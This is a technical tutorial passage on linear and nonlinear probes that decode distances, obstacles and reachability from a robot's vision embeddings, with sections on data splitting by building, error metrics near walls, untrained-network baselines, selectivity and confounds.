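The simplest target is the distance to the nearest surface within a sector, such as 60 to 120 degrees to the left of the robot's heading. Its errors are in metres, and anyone can check a label with a tape measure. The distance needs a cap at the sensor's range, which is 5 m for Jin and Shimada's drone, because a wall at 6 m looks the same in the image as one at 9 m. The distance can jump from 3 m to 1 m when a door frame enters the sector, and it doesn't show where in the sector the obstacle is.

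A yes/no target, such as "wall within 1 m on the left", is closer to a decision like whether to brake. Small errors in the measured distance change the label only near the threshold. But this target treats walls at 0.1 m and 0.9 m the same, although only the closer one is an emergency.

Neither target shows whether the robot can get past an obstacle. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, used reachability instead. They placed points every 30 degrees on three circles around a simulated robot, with radii of 2, 4 and 6 grid steps, which gives 36 yes/no labels per frame. A point counts as reachable if the robot can occupy a grid position within 0.71 grid steps of it. The route doesn't matter, so a point on the far side of a table can count as reachable even though the table blocks the direct path.

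A local map can account for the route to each cell. Jin and Shimada start from the drone's cell, repeatedly add free cells that share an edge with a cell already reached, and record the number of steps to each. The map covers only the camera's field of view, so a cell counts as unreachable if the drone would have to leave that area to get there. Anyone building such a map from raw obstacles should first enlarge them by the robot's radius, or gaps too narrow for the robot will count as open.

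Maps give the most detail, but a probe has to predict hundreds or thousands of cells, which takes more data. Some cells are also hidden behind obstacles. A probe may fill these in from typical room shapes, so it makes sense to score visible and hidden cells separately.

The clearance behind the robot and the speed of a person walking past are poor targets for a probe that reads the embedding of one image. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed networks that predict how simple simulated machines move. For one network that works from short sequences of images, they gave the probe three consecutive embeddings instead of one.

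A good probe target is also hard to predict without the image. Jin and Shimada trained a probe to predict where an expert pilot would fly, using the embedding, the drone's velocity and the goal. They chose the expert's positions over the next 16 steps because the current velocity alone largely predicts the velocity one step later. A probe trained to predict that next velocity could have scored well with almost any embedding.

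### Labels from simulators, lidar and maps

A simulator is the easiest source of labels, since it already stores the position of every surface, but the engineer still has to check which distance the software calculates. In LCLA, for example, Subedi and colleagues measure the distance to the centre of each cluster of blocked cells, not to the nearest surface. If a cluster covers a 2 m stretch of wall and the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, level with one end of the stretch, the centre is 1.12 m away. A probe that correctly predicted 0.5 m to the surface would appear to be wrong by 0.62 m.

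On a real robot, lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can label camera frames automatically. But many cheap units scan only one horizontal plane. NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* shows a robot colliding with a chair because its lidar did not detect the upper part. A label from that lidar would mark the space as free, so a probe that correctly detected the chair would be scored as wrong. Glass causes a similar problem because laser pulses can pass through it.

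A delay between the lidar scan and the camera image also introduces error into distance labels. NAVER LABS Europe's own robot drives at 0.7 m/s, so a delay of 0.1 s would shift the distance to a wall ahead by 7 cm.

With a surveyed map, an engineer scans the building once, tracks the robot's position in the scan and calculates the distance to each surface. This can cover tall furniture and glass, but the map becomes outdated when someone moves a chair. Errors in the robot's estimated position also cause errors in the labels. If the labels are typically off by 10 cm, the test cannot show that a probe is accurate to 3 cm. It is therefore worth measuring the distances for a few dozen frames by hand, especially close to walls.

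A probe trained on labels from simulation may work in the simulator but fail on the robot, because even photorealistic simulated images differ from real ones. A small set of real frames can show whether it fails, even if the set is too small for training.

### Collecting enough near misses

A competent robot seldom collides, so ordinary drives contain few collision frames, which matter most. Dwivedi and colleagues used trajectories from human drivers who deliberately bumped into things. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random commands with occasional bursts of high energy, and started each run from a random position.

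An engineer can collect embeddings of single images without driving the robot. In a simulator, the engineer can place the camera 0.2 m from a wall, at any angle and in any lighting, and save the embedding. Collecting memory states requires complete drives because each state depends on earlier frames.

The number of separate approaches to a wall matters more than the number of frames. Two near misses of 100 frames each give 200 labelled frames, but they show only two walls.

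### Choosing the layer and freezing the network

The engineer should record the embedding where the controller receives it, because LCLA's probe scores for the expert's layer did not carry over to the copy that drives the robot.

The vision network has to stay frozen while the probe trains. If the distance labels could change its weights, training could add distance information to the embedding, and a good score would not show that the original network encoded distance. In practice, the engineer runs the frozen network over all frames once, saves the embeddings and trains the probe on the saved file.

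Images must go through the same cropping, scaling and depth limits as on the robot, because even a small mismatch can change a probe's results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a study of language models, reports a probe that scored close to chance when the software inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer.

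Before training, it helps to subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its spread. Otherwise, a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight, which many probes penalise. The averages and spreads should come from the training frames only, as in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), so that nothing from the test set influences the probe.

### Splitting by building and trajectory

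Randomly splitting video frames between training and test sets is a common mistake. Almost every test frame then has a near copy in the training set, so a probe can score well by memorising. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a robot makes 50 drives, each through a different corridor, and records 200 frames per drive. The engineer wants to decode the corridor's width from the embedding, but its 8 coordinates reflect only wall colour and lighting, which are unrelated to width. Both the embedding and the label therefore stay constant within each drive.

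When labels are pure noise, an ordinary least-squares fit with $p$ coordinates and $n$ independent examples has an expected R² on its own training data of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1} .$$

With 10,000 independent frames, this would be 8/9,999, or less than 0.001, so an R² of 0.16 would look like a real finding. But the engineer has only 50 independent examples, and 8/49 is 0.16. A random split by frame would not reveal the problem, because the test frames are copies of training frames and the test score would also be about 0.16. In new corridors, the same probe would on average do worse than guessing the mean width.

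Longer embeddings make this worse. With 32 coordinates, the expected R² from noise is 0.65, and with 49 or more, the fit can match all 50 widths perfectly. A clearance that changes during the drive provides more than one independent example per drive, but far fewer than one per frame. Subedi and colleagues' 53,556 probe states came from 215 episodes, and Dwivedi and colleagues' 28,000 training samples came from 59 episodes. Both studies tested their probes on separate episodes.

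Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect on networks that separate surface colour from shading in an animated film. Splitting the data randomly by frame instead of by scene raised the scores of three network designs by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, equivalent to a squared error about a third lower. With longer training, the gap exceeded 10 decibels, a more than tenfold difference in squared error.

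Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe on one layer scored 24%, well below chance, because each test example resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised the score to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. A leaky split is therefore not useful for choosing a layer either.

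Assigning each whole drive to either the training set or the test set may not be enough if the robot revisits the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined nuScenes, a driving dataset already split by sequence, and found that about 85% of test samples lay within 5 m of a training sample. A network could do well by recognising the street and recalling its map. When the researchers separated the data by location, some methods lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

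For an indoor robot, the safest choice is to hold out entire buildings. If only one building is available, the engineer can hold out a floor or a wing, but the score then applies only to that building. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes software that finds near-duplicate images across the two sets.

The engineer needs a third group of buildings, the validation set, for choosing the layer, the type of probe and its settings. The test buildings should not be used for these choices. Ding (2026) followed this procedure in *Beyond the Training Cameras* for probes that decode a camera's viewing direction, with 33 rendered scenes for training, 7 for validation and 8 for testing.

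Ding also tested the probes at camera positions far from those used for training. Near the training positions, a small network that received only measured outlines and shadows was as accurate as probes on large vision models. Farther away, its average error rose to 63 degrees, while the errors of probes on seven of the eight vision models stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. An equivalent test for a robot would train the probe on clearances above 0.5 m and test it at 0.3 m. A probe that stays accurate at 0.3 m is less likely to depend on a shortcut that works only at familiar distances.

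### Ridge regression for distances

Ridge regression is a good first probe for a distance. It predicts $\hat y = w^\top z + b$, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and chooses the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - w^\top z_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the true distance in frame $i$ and $z_i$ is the embedding. The second term discourages large weights, which helps when there are many coordinates and few independent examples. The engineer tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one with the lowest error in the validation buildings.

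In the earlier corridor example, the embedding is $z_1 = (l + r)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (l - r)/\sqrt{2}$. Three frames are enough to find the probe for the left clearance $l$ if $\lambda$ is zero:

| Left and right clearance | Embedding | Equation for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 1 m | (1.41, 0) | $1.41\,w_1 + b = 1$ |
| 2 m, 2 m | (2.83, 0) | $2.83\,w_1 + b = 2$ |
| 1 m, 3 m | (2.83, −1.41) | $2.83\,w_1 - 1.41\,w_2 + b = 1$ |

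The first two equations give $w_1 = 0.71$ and $b = 0$, and the third then gives $w_2 = 0.71$. The probe is therefore $\hat l = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. For the embedding (2.83, −1.41), it returns 1 m, the correct distance to the left wall.

If every training corridor is 4 m wide, $z_1$ is always 2.83, and ridge regression gives it no weight because the unpenalized constant can replace it. With a very small $\lambda$, the probe becomes $\hat l = 2 + 0.71\,z_2$. It is almost perfect in any 4 m corridor, including new ones. In a 2 m corridor, it overestimates the left clearance by 1 m everywhere, so a wall 0.3 m away appears to be 1.3 m away. The embedding contains the right information, but the probe could fit the training data without it. The training set therefore needs buildings that differ from each other as well as from those in the test set.

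Angles need a small adjustment because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Ding, like Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, trained probes to predict the angle's sine and cosine and converted the two predictions back into an angle.

### Logistic regression for yes/no quantities

For a yes/no quantity such as "the cell ahead is blocked", logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

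$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z_i + b)}} .$$

With $y_i = 1$ for a blocked cell and $y_i = 0$ for a free one, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, c\,y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \right] ,$$

usually with the same penalty on large weights. Setting $c$ above 1 makes a missed obstacle cost more than a false alarm, which helps when blocked cells are rare. The probe's boundary between "blocked" and "free" is flat: a straight line for two coordinates and a plane for three.

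### When a linear probe fails

Imagine a robot that always drives along the centre line of a corridor 2 m wide, so that each wall is 1 m away. It turns its camera left and right, and one coordinate of the embedding holds the angle $\varphi$ between the camera's direction and the corridor. The target is the distance straight ahead to the wall, which is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sin\lvert\varphi\rvert} ,$$

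capped at 5 m. At 30 degrees to the left or the right, the distance is 2 m. At 60 degrees to either side, it is 1.15 m. If the robot looks left as often as right, the best straight line through these data is flat. A linear probe then always predicts the average distance and has an R² of zero. A small network can learn the curve and predict the distance almost perfectly.

The probe can predict the distance correctly even if the embedding contains only the angle. The walls in the training data were always 1 m to the robot's side, so the probe could work out the distance from the angle. If the robot moves to 0.5 m from the left wall and looks 30 degrees to the left, the wall ahead is 1 m away, but the probe still predicts 2 m.

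In other cases, the embedding does encode the quantity, but nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through a fixed nonlinear function that loses no information. Linear probes recovered the state poorly from the output, while small networks recovered it perfectly.

### Probes for curved relations and maps

A typical small network for this purpose has two hidden layers:

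$$\hat y = w_3^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\right) + b_3 .$$

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used layers of 128 and 64 units and ended training when validation error stopped improving. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* used two layers of 256 units.

Boosted trees are another option. Each tree applies a series of splits, such as whether coordinate 17 is above 0.4, and outputs a number. Training adds trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the remaining errors. The prediction is the sum $\hat y = \sum_m \eta\,h_m(z)$, where $h_m$ is the output of tree $m$ and $\eta$ is a small step size. Dwivedi and colleagues used trees up to 10 splits deep, with logistic loss for yes/no quantities and squared error for distances. Training and testing them took 8 seconds.

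Trees split on one coordinate at a time, so when clearance is encoded across several coordinates, they have to approximate a slope with many small steps. Ridge regression does not have this problem. Tree predictions also level off outside the range of the training data, so a tree probe trained only on clearances above 0.5 m will almost never predict 0.3 m.

For a map, the probe is a decoder that turns the embedding into a value for every cell. Jin and Shimada's decoder predicts whether each cell is reachable and how many steps away it is. Apart from learned weights that balance the two terms, its loss is

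$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lvert\Omega\rvert}\sum_{u \in \Omega} \mathrm{BCE}_c(\hat m_u, m_u) + \frac{1}{\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{R}} H(\hat s_u - s_u) .$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all cells in the map, and BCE is the weighted logistic loss from above. The second term compares predicted and true step counts over only the reachable cells $\mathcal{R}$. $H$ is the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones, so that a few very wrong cells do not dominate training. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) and *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) looked for maps in the memory state instead.

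| Probe | If it works in new buildings | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge or logistic regression | A weighted sum gives the quantity, and a controller's first layer could calculate it the same way | The quantity may be missing, present in a curved form, or hard to learn from so few examples |
| Boosted trees or a small network | The embedding allows the quantity to be worked out, but the probe may be doing much of the work | The quantity is more likely to be missing, though too little data can look the same |
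| Map decoder | The embedding reflects the layout, at least in the cells the camera can see | The layout may be missing, or the decoder may need more data; single distances may still be decodable |

It makes sense to start with a linear probe and then train a nonlinear one on the same split. If the nonlinear probe scores much higher, this suggests a nonlinear relation between the embeddings and the labels. If both do equally well, there is little reason to prefer the nonlinear one.

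### Measuring dangerous errors

The usual score for a distance is R² on the test set:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2} .$$

A probe's R² depends on how much the clearance varies, as well as on the size of the errors. With typical errors of 0.2 m, R² is 0.995 if clearances are spread evenly from 0 to 10 m, but only 0.52 if they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 m. R² scores from an open hall and a narrow corridor are therefore not comparable. Average error in metres is easier to interpret.

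An R² pooled over several targets can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* reports an overall R² that sums the squared errors and the variation of all its targets before dividing. Suppose a robot engineer did the same for forward distance (total variation 100, squared error 5) and left clearance (total variation 4, squared error 4). The overall R² would be 0.91, even though the probe for left clearance does no better than guessing the average.

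Averages over all frames can be just as misleading. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 test frames, the wall is between 1 m and 5 m away and the probe is off by 5 cm. In the other 50, the wall is 0.3 m away and the probe predicts 0.7 m. The average error is under 7 cm and R² is about 0.99. But if the robot relied on this probe to brake at 0.5 m, it would not brake in any of the 50 frames where it needed to.

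Probes often overestimate the shortest distances, because least squares pulls predictions towards the average when the embedding gives only an uncertain indication of distance. Engineers should therefore report errors separately for each range of distances, such as under 0.5 m and from 0.5 to 1 m, and count overestimates separately from underestimates. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a similar pattern in their simulated cart and pole, where errors in predicted velocity were largest at high speeds.

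Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe detects rare obstacles. If the way ahead is blocked in 200 of 10,000 frames, a probe that always predicts "free" is 98% accurate. A probe that detects 150 of the 200 and raises 300 false alarms is only 96.5% accurate, but far more useful. The share of blocked frames that the probe misses, here 25%, measures the danger directly. The distribution of misses also matters, because missing every frame of one approach could cause a collision, while missing only the first few frames of each approach may just delay braking.

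Dwivedi and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Their best probe for robots that search for objects scored 0.75 for the point two grid steps ahead, where random guessing would score 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't show how many obstacles a probe would miss at the threshold an engineer chooses.

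The probe's probabilities should also be calibrated. For example, the way should be blocked in about 90% of the frames where the probe gives a 90% chance that it is. To check this, the engineer groups the test frames by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share of its frames in which the way was blocked.

Collecting extra near misses miscalibrates the probe for normal driving. Suppose half of the training frames are blocked, compared with 2% in normal driving. If blocked and clear frames each look the same as they do in normal driving, the engineer can correct the probe by multiplying its odds by 0.02/0.98. A prediction of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. The correction doesn't change how the probe ranks the frames, but a threshold of 50% would catch far fewer obstacles than before. The engineer should set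 the threshold after the correction, based on how many misses are acceptable.

Each score also needs a margin of error, calculated by repeatedly resampling whole buildings or drives. Resampling single frames would make the score look far more certain than it is, because frames from the same building or drive are often similar. Splitting the data by frame is misleading for the same reason.

A probe's error needs a baseline for comparison, even when it is measured in physical units. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), ridge probes located a robot arm's gripper to within 34 mm using the network trained for the task, and to within 29 mm using a general-purpose network trained on ordinary photographs.

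## Deciding what a good probe score shows

Suppose a probe predicts from the embedding whether the way ahead is blocked, and it is right in 90% of frames from buildings that were not in its training data. That score alone doesn't show that the vision network detects obstacles, because the probe may have learned to detect them itself. If a vision network only shuffled the pixels of each image, its output would still contain everything in the image, and a large probe with enough labelled frames could learn obstacle detection from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this objection for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, arguing that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

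The probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with obstacles. For example, if the dead ends in the training buildings are dim, a probe can score well by detecting brightness.

To judge a score, engineers compare it with scores from probes that are given less information. The numbers below are invented, for a robot that has a 256-number embedding and whose path is blocked in 20% of frames. Every score except the one in the first row comes from a logistic regression, using the same split of buildings into training and test sets.

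| What the probe receives | Accuracy (invented) | What a clearly higher score for the trained embedding rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it always guesses "free" | 0.80 | The probe has only learned that most frames are free |
| Goal, speed and last action | 0.83 | The robot's own state gives the answer away |
| The image, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | 0.84 | A coarse image already gives the answer |
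| Embedding from an untrained network | 0.86 | The network's shape alone explains the score |
| Embedding from the trained network | 0.90 | – |

In 1,000 test frames, always guessing "free" produces 200 errors, a probe on the untrained network 140, and a probe on the trained network 100. Random weights therefore account for 60 of the 100 errors that the probe on the trained network avoids compared with guessing. The engineer may conclude that the embedding carries information about whether the way is blocked. If the 40-error gap between the two networks holds up across buildings and several sets of random weights, the engineer may also conclude that training made this information easier to extract.

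The table says nothing about whether the controller uses the information, or how many of the 100 errors are missed obstacles.

### Simple image baselines

A probe on the shrunken image shows how easy the quantity was to read before the vision network processed it. With a depth camera, this baseline can be hard to beat because the central pixels already give the distance ahead. In Ding's test, the networks made viewing direction easier to read. Near the training cameras, linear probes were off by 11 to 40 degrees on average when reading the networks' inputs, and by 2 to 7 degrees when reading their internal layers.

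The baseline should have about as many inputs as the embedding, which is why the image in the table has 256 pixels. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines whether a language model's internal numbers distinguish texts it was trained on from other texts, beyond what simple features of the texts reveal. The obvious method is to subtract a control probe's accuracy on the simple features from the main probe's accuracy on the internal numbers. In simulations with no real effect, this method gave a false positive in 3% of cases when the control probe had 96 inputs, as many as the main probe, and in 99% of cases when it had 1,200. The larger control probe had more weights to estimate from the same data, so it scored worse, and the subtraction made the main probe look better. Comparing a 256-number embedding with all 4,800 pixels of a depth image could inflate the embedding's advantage in the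 same way.

A much stronger probe on the full image serves a different purpose, because it estimates how well anything could do with this camera. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what some simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. If a large network trained directly on the robot's images reached 0.96, the embedding would recover

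$$\frac{0.90 - 0.84}{0.96 - 0.84} = 0.5$$

of the range between the shrunken image and the full one. The same raw score can mean very different things on this scale. For a model of gene activity, Garg found R² values of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But a simple technical measurement already gave 0.60 on the first and only 0.13 on the second, so the model recovered a similar share of the range, 57% and 52%.

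### Untrained networks

Linear probes can recover spatial information from vision networks with random weights. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) moved a simulated agent around a virtual room and passed its views through networks built for object recognition. Linear probes recovered the agent's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at locations not used to train the probes. The probes performed far better than chance even when the networks had random weights.

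A probe can score well on an untrained network because each output of a random network is some arbitrary function of the pixels. A nearby wall changes a large part of the image, so it changes many of these outputs, and a probe can find a useful combination of them. But the test views came from the same room as the training views, which lets a probe interpolate between familiar images. An untrained network might do considerably worse in new buildings.

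If the trained and untrained networks score equally well, the embedding still contains the quantity, but the engineer can't credit training for it. This distinction matters for claims about what a robot "has learned". Dwivedi and colleagues included untrained networks in their comparison of navigation agents.

Comparing the trained network with one untrained network is not enough, because some random weights give higher probe scores for a given quantity than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating random networks as the null hypothesis of a statistical test. Its title refers to researchers who scanned a dead salmon and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent brain activity related to human emotions. If the trained network scores higher than each of 19 untrained networks, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Engineers can also randomise only some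 layers to see which ones the score depends on.

The salmon's apparent brain activity came from testing many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. An engineer who probes 5 layers for 20 quantities runs 100 tests, and about 5 will pass a 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test has to reach a p-value of 0.0005. Reaching that by comparing the trained network only with random ones would take at least 1,999 random networks, so it's better to decide in advance on the few quantities that matter.

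The baseline is also an estimate, so the comparison should include its uncertainty. Braun's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after the calculation included that uncertainty. For the robot, this means repeatedly resampling whole buildings, giving the untrained network new random weights, and recomputing the gap between the trained and untrained networks.

### Goal, speed and last action

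A robot usually slows down near obstacles, so its speed alone can predict whether the way is blocked. This baseline matters most when probing the memory state or a controller layer, because both receive the speed and the goal directly. An agent trained without a camera, like those in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, provides a stricter baseline.

The embedding of a single image is computed without the robot's speed, so the engineer should also check whether combining the embedding with the robot's own state improves the probe's score. One probe receives only that state (the goal, speed and last action), and another receives the state plus the embedding. If the second scores clearly higher, the embedding contributes information that the state does not.

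If the robot's last action alone predicts the obstacle well, ordinary drives are a poor test of the embedding, and the engineer should collect images with the camera placed independently of how the robot would drive. The embedding may still be informative, because the last action may predict the obstacle only because the controller detected it a moment earlier and began to turn.

### Random labels and selectivity

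Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these assignments, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

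$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels} .$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network looks slightly better than the linear probe on the real labels, but it can learn nearly anything. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not reliably help.

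Images don't come divided into words, so the engineer has to decide which images should share a random label. Giving each building its own label doesn't work, because a probe can't predict the labels of new buildings and will score at chance there, however much it can memorise. One option is to sort all the images into a few hundred groups by appearance and give each group a random label, since the same groups will appear in new buildings.

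Another option is to train control probes after giving each drive the labels of a different drive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this with sequences of symbols, keeping each sequence of labels intact. Its control probes scored no better than guessing from position in the sequence, while most of its real probes were almost perfect. On a robot, swapping labels this way preserves patterns such as walls being closer towards the end of a drive. If a control probe beats the majority guess, it may be using such a pattern.

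For distances, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with the share of the error that the probe removes:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real labels}}{\text{error on shuffled labels}} .$$

If the probe's error is 0.2 m on the real clearances and 0.8 m on shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.75. That paper averages the control error over ten shuffles because a single shuffle can be unusually easy or hard.

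### Does selectivity measure the probe or the embedding?

Selectivity is supposed to separate the probe's contribution from that of the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running a control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With a small network as the probe, control-task accuracy fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on the copy. It should have stayed the same if the control task measured only the probe.

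Testing probes on a random model can reverse a comparison between them. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a short prefix to make the language model output the label. On the trained model, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared. But on the random model, it learned the real parts of speech with only 13% accuracy, compared with 39% and 48% for the other two, which suggests that the method itself contributes the least to its accuracy.

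Hewitt and Liang had already noticed that some representations make memorising easier, and saw this as a reason to report selectivity. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). They suggested that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read. They also recommended using control tasks alongside untrained networks.

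*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an alternative called a control function, which keeps the real labels and changes the representation. Researchers can then measure how much information about the labels the change removes.

I would therefore not rank two vision networks by selectivity alone. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same embedding and for deciding whether to trust a network probe's extra accuracy over a linear probe.

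### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They count the bits needed to send the labels, as compactly as possible, to someone who already has the embeddings. A clear relation between embeddings and labels makes the message short.

In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With $S - 1$ further blocks after the first one, the total is

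$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{embeddings}) ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks gives to the correct labels.

In an invented example, 1,000 yes/no labels come in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. On one embedding, the probe gives the correct labels a typical probability of 0.8 in the second block, 0.85 in the third and 0.9 in the fourth, so these blocks take 32, 47 and 91 bits, for a total of 270. On another embedding, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the total is 439 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needed far more examples.

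For ELMo's layer 1, Voita and Titov's large probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones. That looks like a small difference, but sending the real labels took 96 kilobits and sending the random ones took 515. For layer 0, the lowest, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real labels still had the shorter code (173 kilobits compared with 302). Changing the size of the probe barely affected these results, so there was no need to search for a selective probe.

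With robot data, each block should consist of whole buildings or drives, for the same reason that the test set should. A short code doesn't show which property of the image the probe uses. If every dead end is dim, the labels will have a short code even when the embedding contains only brightness.

### Why a short embedding changes the priorities

ELMo's embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, so a linear probe for 45 parts of speech has about 46,000 parameters, enough to memorise many training labels. A linear probe for "blocked ahead" on an 8-number embedding has only 9 parameters, one weight per coordinate and a constant. If it were trained on 10,000 independent frames with random labels, half of them "blocked", it would classify only about 51% of those same frames correctly. Its selectivity is therefore practically its accuracy minus chance, so measuring selectivity gives the engineer almost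 no new information.

Running the random labels once is still a useful check on the software. Braun points out that a pipeline that does better than chance on random labels has a leak somewhere, often in how it scales or splits the data.

Repeated scenes are a bigger problem for such a small probe. If the embedding hardly changes within a corridor, a probe with nine parameters can usually fit any labelling of nine corridors exactly. An engineer's time is better spent recording more buildings than running control tasks.

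Control tasks become useful again with a nonlinear probe. A network with layers of 128 and 64 units, like the one used by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, has 9,473 parameters even when it takes only 8 coordinates as input.

### Correlated causes

A probe with nine parameters can also measure the wrong quantity. Suppose its score is 1 if the way is blocked and 0 if it is free, plus 0.5 if the corridor is dim. Free corridors score 0 or 0.5 and blocked ones score 1 or 1.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them perfectly. In a building twice as dark, the darkness alone might add 1, and the probe would classify every free corridor as blocked.

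Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a similar example to show that accuracy cannot reveal this problem, then measures how common it is in language models. In one test, probes predicted whether a restaurant review praised the service. Klein chose training reviews in which opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. On one model, several probes were statistically tied for the best accuracy. Changing only what a review said about the food shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. An engineer choosing among these probes by accuracy could not tell which was least affected.

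The correlation in the probe's training data caused most of this systematic shift. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated, the probes learned the correlation. With balanced training data, the shift mostly disappeared.

A robot engineer can apply this by building a training set with equal numbers of dim and bright corridors among both the blocked frames and the free ones. In a simulator, the engineer can then switch the lights while leaving every object in place, and measure how much the probe's output changes. This is a much cleaner test than editing text. Klein had two language models check the text edits, and both models accepted between 41% and 93% of them, depending on the dataset.

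If the data can't be balanced, it helps to choose the probe by its accuracy on the conflicting frames, such as bright dead ends and dim open corridors. When Klein did the equivalent, the unwanted shift fell in all three datasets where the usual choice was sensitive, and average accuracy dropped by at most about one point. These checks only cover causes the engineer has thought of, so it makes sense to list several before training the probe: lighting, floor texture, the robot's speed, and its distance from the end of the route.

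Another approach is to remove brightness from the embedding by linear regression before probing. This works only if the probe is also linear. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used regression to remove chemical composition from models of molecules, then probed for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression correctly failed to predict the mass, but boosted trees still predicted it with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95, because the regression had removed only the linear traces of composition and the trees could use the rest.

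### What a failed probe means

A low probe score may well mean that the information is missing, and Belinkov recounts that some early papers drew this conclusion from low scores. But the embedding could also encode the information nonlinearly, the probe may have had too few examples, or the engineer may have probed the wrong layer.

When a probe fails, the engineer should first check the images and labels. If a large network trained directly on the images also fails, the obstacle may be out of view or the labels may be wrong, and the probe's failure is not evidence about the embedding. If that network succeeds, the engineer can probe the vision network layer by layer. If a probe can recover a quantity from an early layer but not from the embedding, later layers have either discarded it or changed it into a form the probe can't use.

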